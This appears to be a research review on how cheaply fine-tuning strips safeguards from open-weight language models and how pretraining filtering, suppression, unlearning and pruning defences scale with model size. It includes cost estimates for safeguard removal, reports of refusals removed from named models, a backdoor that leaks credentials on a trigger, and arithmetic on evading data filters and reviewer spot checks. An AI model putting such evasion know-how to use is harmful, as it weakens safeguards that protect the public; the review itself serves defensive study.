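In their August 2026 review, Casper and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They checked the documentation of the most downloaded 2025 model from each of ten organisations, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. Six of the ten described at least some safety filtering of training data, but only gpt-oss's documentation described tampering tests. The other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

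The review's list of models dates from October 2025, and at least one newer case now exists. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes how the company tested Inkling and Inkling-Small with its own evaluations, with four outside organisations, and with a fine-tuning study meant to bring out their worst-case capabilities. The company's model page for *Inkling-NVFP4*, a compressed version, mentions that it used variants with refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company concluded that releasing the models was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is the same kind of argument OpenAI made, and it has the same weakness.

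*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that developers measure performance after adversarial fine-tuning before they release any model with potential for misuse. To show how vulnerability changes with size, the most useful version of this test would apply the same fine-tuning to several sizes of one model family and report refusals separately from ability. Inkling and Inkling-Small would make a good pair because their general abilities are close but their parameter counts differ by a factor of 3.5.

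### What a small harmful run costs

Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token: about 2 to run the model forwards and 4 to work out how to adjust it. Take a fine-tuning run with 100 harmful examples of 500 tokens each and five passes through the data. The model processes 100 × 500 × 5 = 250,000 tokens. For a 7B model, this takes

250,000 × 6 × 7 billion ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁶ operations,

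and for a 70B model ten times as many. (LoRA takes about a third less, because it doesn't compute adjustments for the frozen parameters.) The same formula gives the cost of pretraining. The table assumes 20 pretraining tokens per parameter for the first two models, the ratio in Souly and colleagues' experiments. For Inkling, it uses the 41 billion parameters that are active for each token and the 45 trillion pretraining tokens that The Decoder reports.

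| Model | Pretraining | Harmful fine-tuning | Pretraining costs more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 1.05 × 10¹⁶ | 560,000 |
| 70B | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.05 × 10¹⁷ | 5.6 million |
| Inkling | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 180 million |

The last column is the ratio of the two token counts, because the parameter count cancels out. Developers pretrain larger models on more text, so the harmful run's compute becomes a smaller fraction of pretraining compute as models grow.

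The run costs very little. Assuming, in round numbers, that a rented graphics card does 300 trillion useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour, the run takes 35 seconds and costs 3 cents for the 7B model. For the 70B model, it takes about six minutes of card time and costs 29 cents. Loading the larger model could take longer than training it.

Now suppose the 70B model learns twice as fast and needs only 50 examples. The attacker saves about three minutes and 15 cents. Even if the 70B model needed only 25 examples and the 7B model needed 100, fine-tuning the larger model would still take two and a half times as much computing. An attacker with the weights has no reason to choose a model for its learning speed, and a developer gains little protection from releasing one that learns slowly. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars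 to overcome a defence that withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

Attackers can also remove safeguards without fine-tuning. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that Financial Times journalists did this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware.

### Memory and hardware

Larger models do need more memory and more computation to run. A parameter stored in the usual 16 bits takes two bytes, so a 7B model needs about 14 gigabytes and a 70B model about 140, before counting working space. Storing each parameter in 4 bits cuts these to about 3.5 and 35. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives similar figures for a 30B model. It would normally need over 55 gigabytes, but Meta compressed it to under 20, small enough for a single consumer graphics card.

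In a mixture-of-experts model, the arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, but the memory needed depends on the total. Inkling needs less arithmetic per token than a dense 70B model, but its 975 billion parameters take up almost two terabytes at 16 bits and about 490 gigabytes at 4 bits. An attacker would need to own or rent a server with many cards.

They would also need it for as long as they wanted to use the model, probably far longer than the few minutes of fine-tuning. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Anthropic reports that after it removed the safeguards from two versions of Zhipu AI's open-weight GLM-5.3, the full model refused 6% of requests and the smaller Flash version refused 14%. Both had lost most of their refusals, but the article says that running the full model at a workable level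 would take an enormous amount of computing.

Hardware requirements probably do more than learning speed to determine which attackers can use a large model. But they are a weak barrier to a well-funded group, and they keep falling as models are compressed and smaller models match the ability of larger ones.

### Where fewer examples make a difference

Learning speed matters when something limits the number of harmful examples that reach the model. A filter is the clearest case. Suppose that a dataset contains 1,000 harmful items and that a model becomes harmful after training on 100 of them. A filter that misses 10% lets 100 through, so 10% is the limit of what the developer can tolerate. If a larger model needs only 25, the limit is 2.5%, and the filter has to catch 97.5% of the harmful items instead of 90%. In general, the highest tolerable miss rate is

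examples needed to cause harm ÷ harmful items in the data.

A filter working exactly at the limit would fail about half the time, because the number of items it misses varies by chance. If it misses each item independently, keeping the chance of failure below 1% would require a miss rate of about 8% in the first case and 1.5% in the second. Stricter filters usually also remove more harmless data, so the developer of the faster-learning model would lose more of it.

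Random checks also become less effective when an attack needs fewer examples. Suppose a company that sells fine-tuning has people read 2% of the examples each customer uploads. If the customer needs 100 harmful examples, the reviewers have an 87% chance of seeing at least one. If 25 are enough, the chance falls to 40%. The company can compensate by testing the finished model, because a model that has stopped refusing is equally easy to spot however few examples it took. This doesn't work for a backdoor unless the tests include the trigger.

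Learning speed also matters when harmful fine-tuning is accidental. A company could switch from a small model to a large one, keep the data and filter that had worked before, and end up with a harmful assistant. Adding more clean data might not help, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset.

The fourfold difference in these examples is invented, because Bowen and colleagues did not estimate how many fewer examples larger models need. Until someone measures that, developers are safest setting their filters by testing the model they intend to use rather than a smaller, cheaper one.

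Attackers are also limited by data, because examples that teach a model to comply are easy to find but data that teaches real expertise is scarce. Wallace and colleagues write that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would probably have. An attacker trying to make a model more capable might therefore benefit from one that learns from fewer examples. However, the gpt-oss results suggest that this kind of training adds little, at least in cybersecurity, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for data limits attackers.

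Companies that download models other people have modified risk getting one with a backdoor. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics card to plant a backdoor in a 7B Qwen model, which then revealed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared in its input. Whoever modifies the model controls all of the training data, so learning speed again doesn't matter. The article also describes joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, who recommend checking cryptographic signatures to confirm that a downloaded file is the one its developer published.

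The same model can move from one situation to the other. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab first offered Inkling 2 Small only through Tinker, its own fine-tuning service, and planned to publish the weights about a week later, once outside safety testing was complete (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The model's learning speed matters while the company can still screen customers' data, but hardly matters once the weights are public.

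## Defences built into pretraining, and how they change with model size

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer screen anyone's fine-tuning data, so any protection has to be in the model. A few harmful examples undo safety training. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during pretraining, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that one version of this defence took more fine-tuning to undo in larger models, up to about 1 billion parameters. Few other defences have been compared across sizes, and the results are mixed.

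### Filtering and suppression

Glarou and Jaggi, of the Swiss university EPFL, pretrained models with 113 million, 224 million, 521 million and 1.03 billion parameters from scratch. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because even small models learn a measurable amount of it, and because it is closely related to biology, which the defence should not affect.

They started with filtering, removing text on the unwanted topic before pretraining. A classifier scored educational web documents for medical content, and they removed the highest-scoring 20% of the text. They deliberately made the filter broad. In their tests, it caught 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical.

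Suppression trains the model against some of the discarded text. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction (gradient ascent) on medical documents, which makes those documents less probable. These steps use a narrower set of documents than the filter removes, because any harmless document in the set would train the model against useful knowledge. In this narrower set, 94% of documents are medical. Suppression adds about 2% to the computation and a third to a half to the memory needed.

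Glarou and Jaggi found that gradient ascent was much harder to undo when they spread it through pretraining. Undoing it then took 13.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, compared with only 6% more when they applied it to the finished 521-million-parameter model. They suggest that the ordinary training steps between the suppression steps keep reinforcing useful predictions while the suppression steps push against medical ones.

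### Counting the tokens an attacker needs

To measure tamper resistance, they also pretrained an unfiltered reference model of each size and recorded its loss on text from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They then fine-tuned each defended model on other PubMed text and counted the tokens it needed to match the reference model's loss. For each model, they searched for the learning rate that required the fewest tokens, because a badly tuned attack makes a defence look stronger than it is.

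A model's loss before the attack poorly predicts its resistance to harmful fine-tuning. An optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, keeps running averages of past adjustments, and the standard version of the method keeps separate averages for the ordinary and suppression steps. When the two kinds of step shared one set of averages in a 113-million-parameter model, medical loss rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but undoing the suppression took about the same number of tokens. Nearly all the extra increase disappeared in the first few fine-tuning steps.

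The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each defended model needed. "Token filtering" hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents. "Unlearning" starts from the finished filtered model and pushes its internal response to medical text towards random values. The suppressed models were also pretrained on filtered data.

| Parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | Unlearning | Suppression | Suppression ÷ filtering |
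|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

Suppression became more than five times harder to undo from the smallest model to the largest. Filtering alone became slightly easier to undo, and unlearning showed no trend.

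The decline for filtering is less than one fine-tuning step, which is too small to mean much. Each step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered models all caught up after about two and a half to three steps. The ratio of 20 is imprecise for the same reason. The rise for suppression, from about 10 steps to 51, is much clearer.

Even so, the filtering result is consistent with larger models learning from fewer examples. A larger reference model predicts medical text better, so a larger defended model has to reach a lower loss to match it, and the larger filtered models did so with no more tokens than the smaller ones.

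Matching the reference model on PubMed text did not fully restore medical ability. When the suppressed 521-million-parameter model reached the target, its loss on medical exam questions was still 2.32 above the reference, compared with 1.54 for the filtered model. Fine-tuning had also damaged the suppressed model's general knowledge more. But suppression's advantage over filtering shrank as the attack continued. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their two largest models on up to 8 and 16 million tokens, and by the end the suppressed models were no worse at medical questions than models with token filtering. The gap closed earlier in the larger model.

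### Tokens, or a share of pretraining

All four models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger ones saw far more text. Dividing the attacker's tokens by the pretraining tokens changes the picture:

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Filtering, share needed | Suppression, share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.0058% | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.0027% | 0.010% |
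| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 0.0012% | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 0.0005% | 0.010% |

By this measure, both defences are weaker in the largest model than in the smallest. Filtering's share falls to about a twelfth, while suppression's falls by about 40%, though not steadily.

The absolute number of tokens matters to an attacker because it determines how much text they have to find and how much computing they have to pay for. Undoing suppression in the largest model would cost about 4 cents on the rented graphics card assumed in the earlier cost estimates. Finding the text could be a bigger obstacle. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or 15 to 20 books. Anyone can download that much medical writing, but it might be hard to assemble for a specialised and dangerous subject. For a filtered model of the same size, only about one book is needed.

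The share of pretraining tokens an attacker needs matters more to a developer who wants to know whether the protection keeps pace with the investment in a model, or how it will work at larger sizes. For a 70B model pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 140 million tokens to undo the suppression if the share stayed at 0.010%, but only about 2 million if the absolute number stopped growing. Results from four much smaller models can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

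### How firm the trend is

For their largest model, at 1.03 billion parameters, Glarou and Jaggi reduced the learning rate of the suppression steps from five times the ordinary rate to three times, to keep general ability comparable across sizes. This gentler setting probably made the model easier to attack, so it is unlikely to have created the trend. Some of the evidence for the trend also doesn't rely on that model. In the three smaller models, they varied the strength of suppression, starting it 60% of the way through pretraining. For the same loss of general ability, suppression took more fine-tuning to undo in larger models, with ratios to filtering of 3.7, 6.8 and 16.0 as size increased. With another optimiser, the ratio rose from 1.9 at 113 million parameters to 3.4 at 224 million, although the larger model had stronger suppression.

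Larger models also took more suppression steps. At one step in 50, the smallest model took about 140 and the largest 1,260, so the extra resistance could come from the additional steps instead of the additional parameters. One test weighs against this explanation, because the 113-million-parameter model became slightly easier to attack when it took gentler suppression steps two and a half times as often. Nobody has run the more direct test of giving models of different sizes the same number of suppression steps.

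Each model was also pretrained only once. The repeat runs changed only the order of the fine-tuning text, so they don't show how much results vary between pretraining runs. Repeating pretraining half a dozen times for the two smallest models would take little compute and show whether a jump like the one between 224 and 521 million parameters could be due to chance.

Glarou and Jaggi suggest that larger models may separate medical knowledge from other knowledge earlier in pretraining, which would let suppression target it more precisely, but they did not check this by examining the models' internal representations. They also caution that their results may not extend to other subjects, larger models or genuinely hazardous knowledge.

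The experiment tested knowledge, and its models had no safety training, so it doesn't contradict Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models tend to become more harmful after poisoned fine-tuning. A model could relearn a suppressed subject slowly but still quickly stop refusing requests about other subjects.

### Filtering at larger sizes

Glarou and Jaggi describe two earlier studies of filtering pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and found that the protection could survive extensive adversarial fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, add that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model but discarded many harmless documents. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how the strength of the protection changes with model size.

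According to Glarou and Jaggi, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford's *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026) found that token filtering became more effective as models got larger. Glarou and Jaggi's newer experiments modestly support this. Undoing token filtering took 1.3 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering in the smallest model, 1.5 times in the next two and 2.2 times in the largest. But Glarou and Jaggi hid 20% of the tokens in the largest model and 15% in the others, so part of the last increase probably comes from heavier filtering.

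Document filtering didn't become more effective. Before any fine-tuning, it raised the loss on medical questions by between 1.2 and 1.4 at every size.

A filter always misses some documents, and a model that learns from fewer examples might pick up a subject from them. Casper and colleagues therefore list whether larger models need stricter filters as an open question. As a rough estimate, if medical and other documents are about equally long, the 1% of medical documents that Glarou and Jaggi's classifier missed would make up about 0.09% of the training text. That would be 2 million tokens for their smallest model and 19 million for their largest, which is nine times as much as an attacker needed to undo suppression.

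The comparison exaggerates the danger, since the missed documents are probably the least medical ones and are scattered throughout pretraining. The steady results for document filtering also suggest that these documents did little extra damage as the models grew. But Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents can matter much more than their share of the data, so a constant miss rate may not give constant protection.

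Filtering also works better against some harms than others. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that filtering makes models more durably safe when developers remove whole fields of science or engineering, but works poorly for narrower scientific topics and for simple tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. They note that one version of filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate dangerous knowledge from closely related useful knowledge, as in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same expertise.

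### Defences that protect refusals

Developers who want refusals to last usually change the safety training. Hossain and colleagues tested defences of this kind in *TamperBench*, but not filtering or similar methods, and they compared sizes only for undefended models. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 on the harmfulness scale across the malicious attacks, while every undefended model of 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85. This difference is small, and the scale also rewards better-written answers.

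All the defended models had about 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B released by the defences' inventors, and the team made 21 more by applying seven defences to three models. Most of the defences barely helped. Four of the seven changed the average harmfulness of the two chat models by no more than 0.04. Two others cut the Llama models' scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning from around 0.4 to below 0.1, but average harmfulness after the attacks was still 0.70 or higher. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect on the other two.

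Some of these defences were designed for weaker attacks, so the team also tested a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in the base version of Llama 3 8B. Against the full attack, neither Booster nor the other defence the team tuned kept harmfulness below 0.82 in any model.

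These results suggest that such defences could help a company that fine-tunes on slightly contaminated data, but would do little to stop someone determined to remove the safeguards. Because Qwen and Llama models of the same size responded so differently to Booster, tests on one family wouldn't show how a defence's effect changes with size.

### Pruning harmful-response parameters

One of the few comparisons above 1 billion parameters suggests that protection gets weaker. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* finds the parameters that a model relies on to write harmful answers but not to do ordinary tasks. The researchers set these parameters, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, to zero, then compared the pruned models with the originals after fine-tuning both on ordinary instructions.

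| Model | Harmfulness without pruning | Harmfulness with pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

The smallest model comes from a different family, so the drop from 88% to 59% could reflect differences between Llama and Qwen. The drop from 59% to 32% is within one family, but it is also uncertain because the average pruned scores differ by only 0.070, with standard deviations across three runs of 0.032 for the 14B model and 0.042 for the 32B model.

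The team also searched for the best pruning settings for each model, selecting candidates from the top 0.004% of parameters in the 8B model, 0.001% in the 14B and 0.0007% in the 32B. The larger models may have kept more of the ability to write harmful answers simply because the team pruned a smaller share of their parameters. The researchers warn against reading much into differences between models, because they were trying to show that such parameters exist rather than to minimise harm.

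Other results in the same paper show the opposite trend. When an attack filled the prompt with hundreds of invented harmful exchanges, pruning reduced harmfulness by 44% in the 8B model, 93% in the 14B and 95% in the 32B. The researchers also compared four Qwen 2.5 models. They could not separate harmful answers from ordinary abilities in the 1.5B model, and could separate them in the 7B model only by significantly reducing its general ability. The separation was cleanest in the 14B and 32B models. Larger models might therefore be easier to prune precisely but no harder to retrain afterwards.

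Pruning doesn't stop a deliberate attacker. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers in all three models, although these were sometimes vague. The team presents pruning as a way to study models, not as a finished defence.

### What strengthens, what weakens and what nobody has tested

| Defence | Sizes compared | Change as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression during pretraining | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Stronger in tokens, weaker as a share of pretraining |
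| Token filtering | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Slightly stronger in tokens |
| Document filtering | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Flat or slightly weaker in tokens |
| Unlearning after pretraining | 113 million to 1.03 billion | No trend |
| Pruning, against ordinary fine-tuning | 8 to 32 billion | Weaker, but the models and settings differ |
| Modified safety training | 8 billion only | Not tested |

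Suppression is the only defence that has clearly become stronger in larger models. That result covers only knowledge, and the models tested were far smaller than those people use. There is also no clean size comparison for other defences, such as early stopping and screening customers' data. No published defence has been shown to make refusals harder to remove as models grow.
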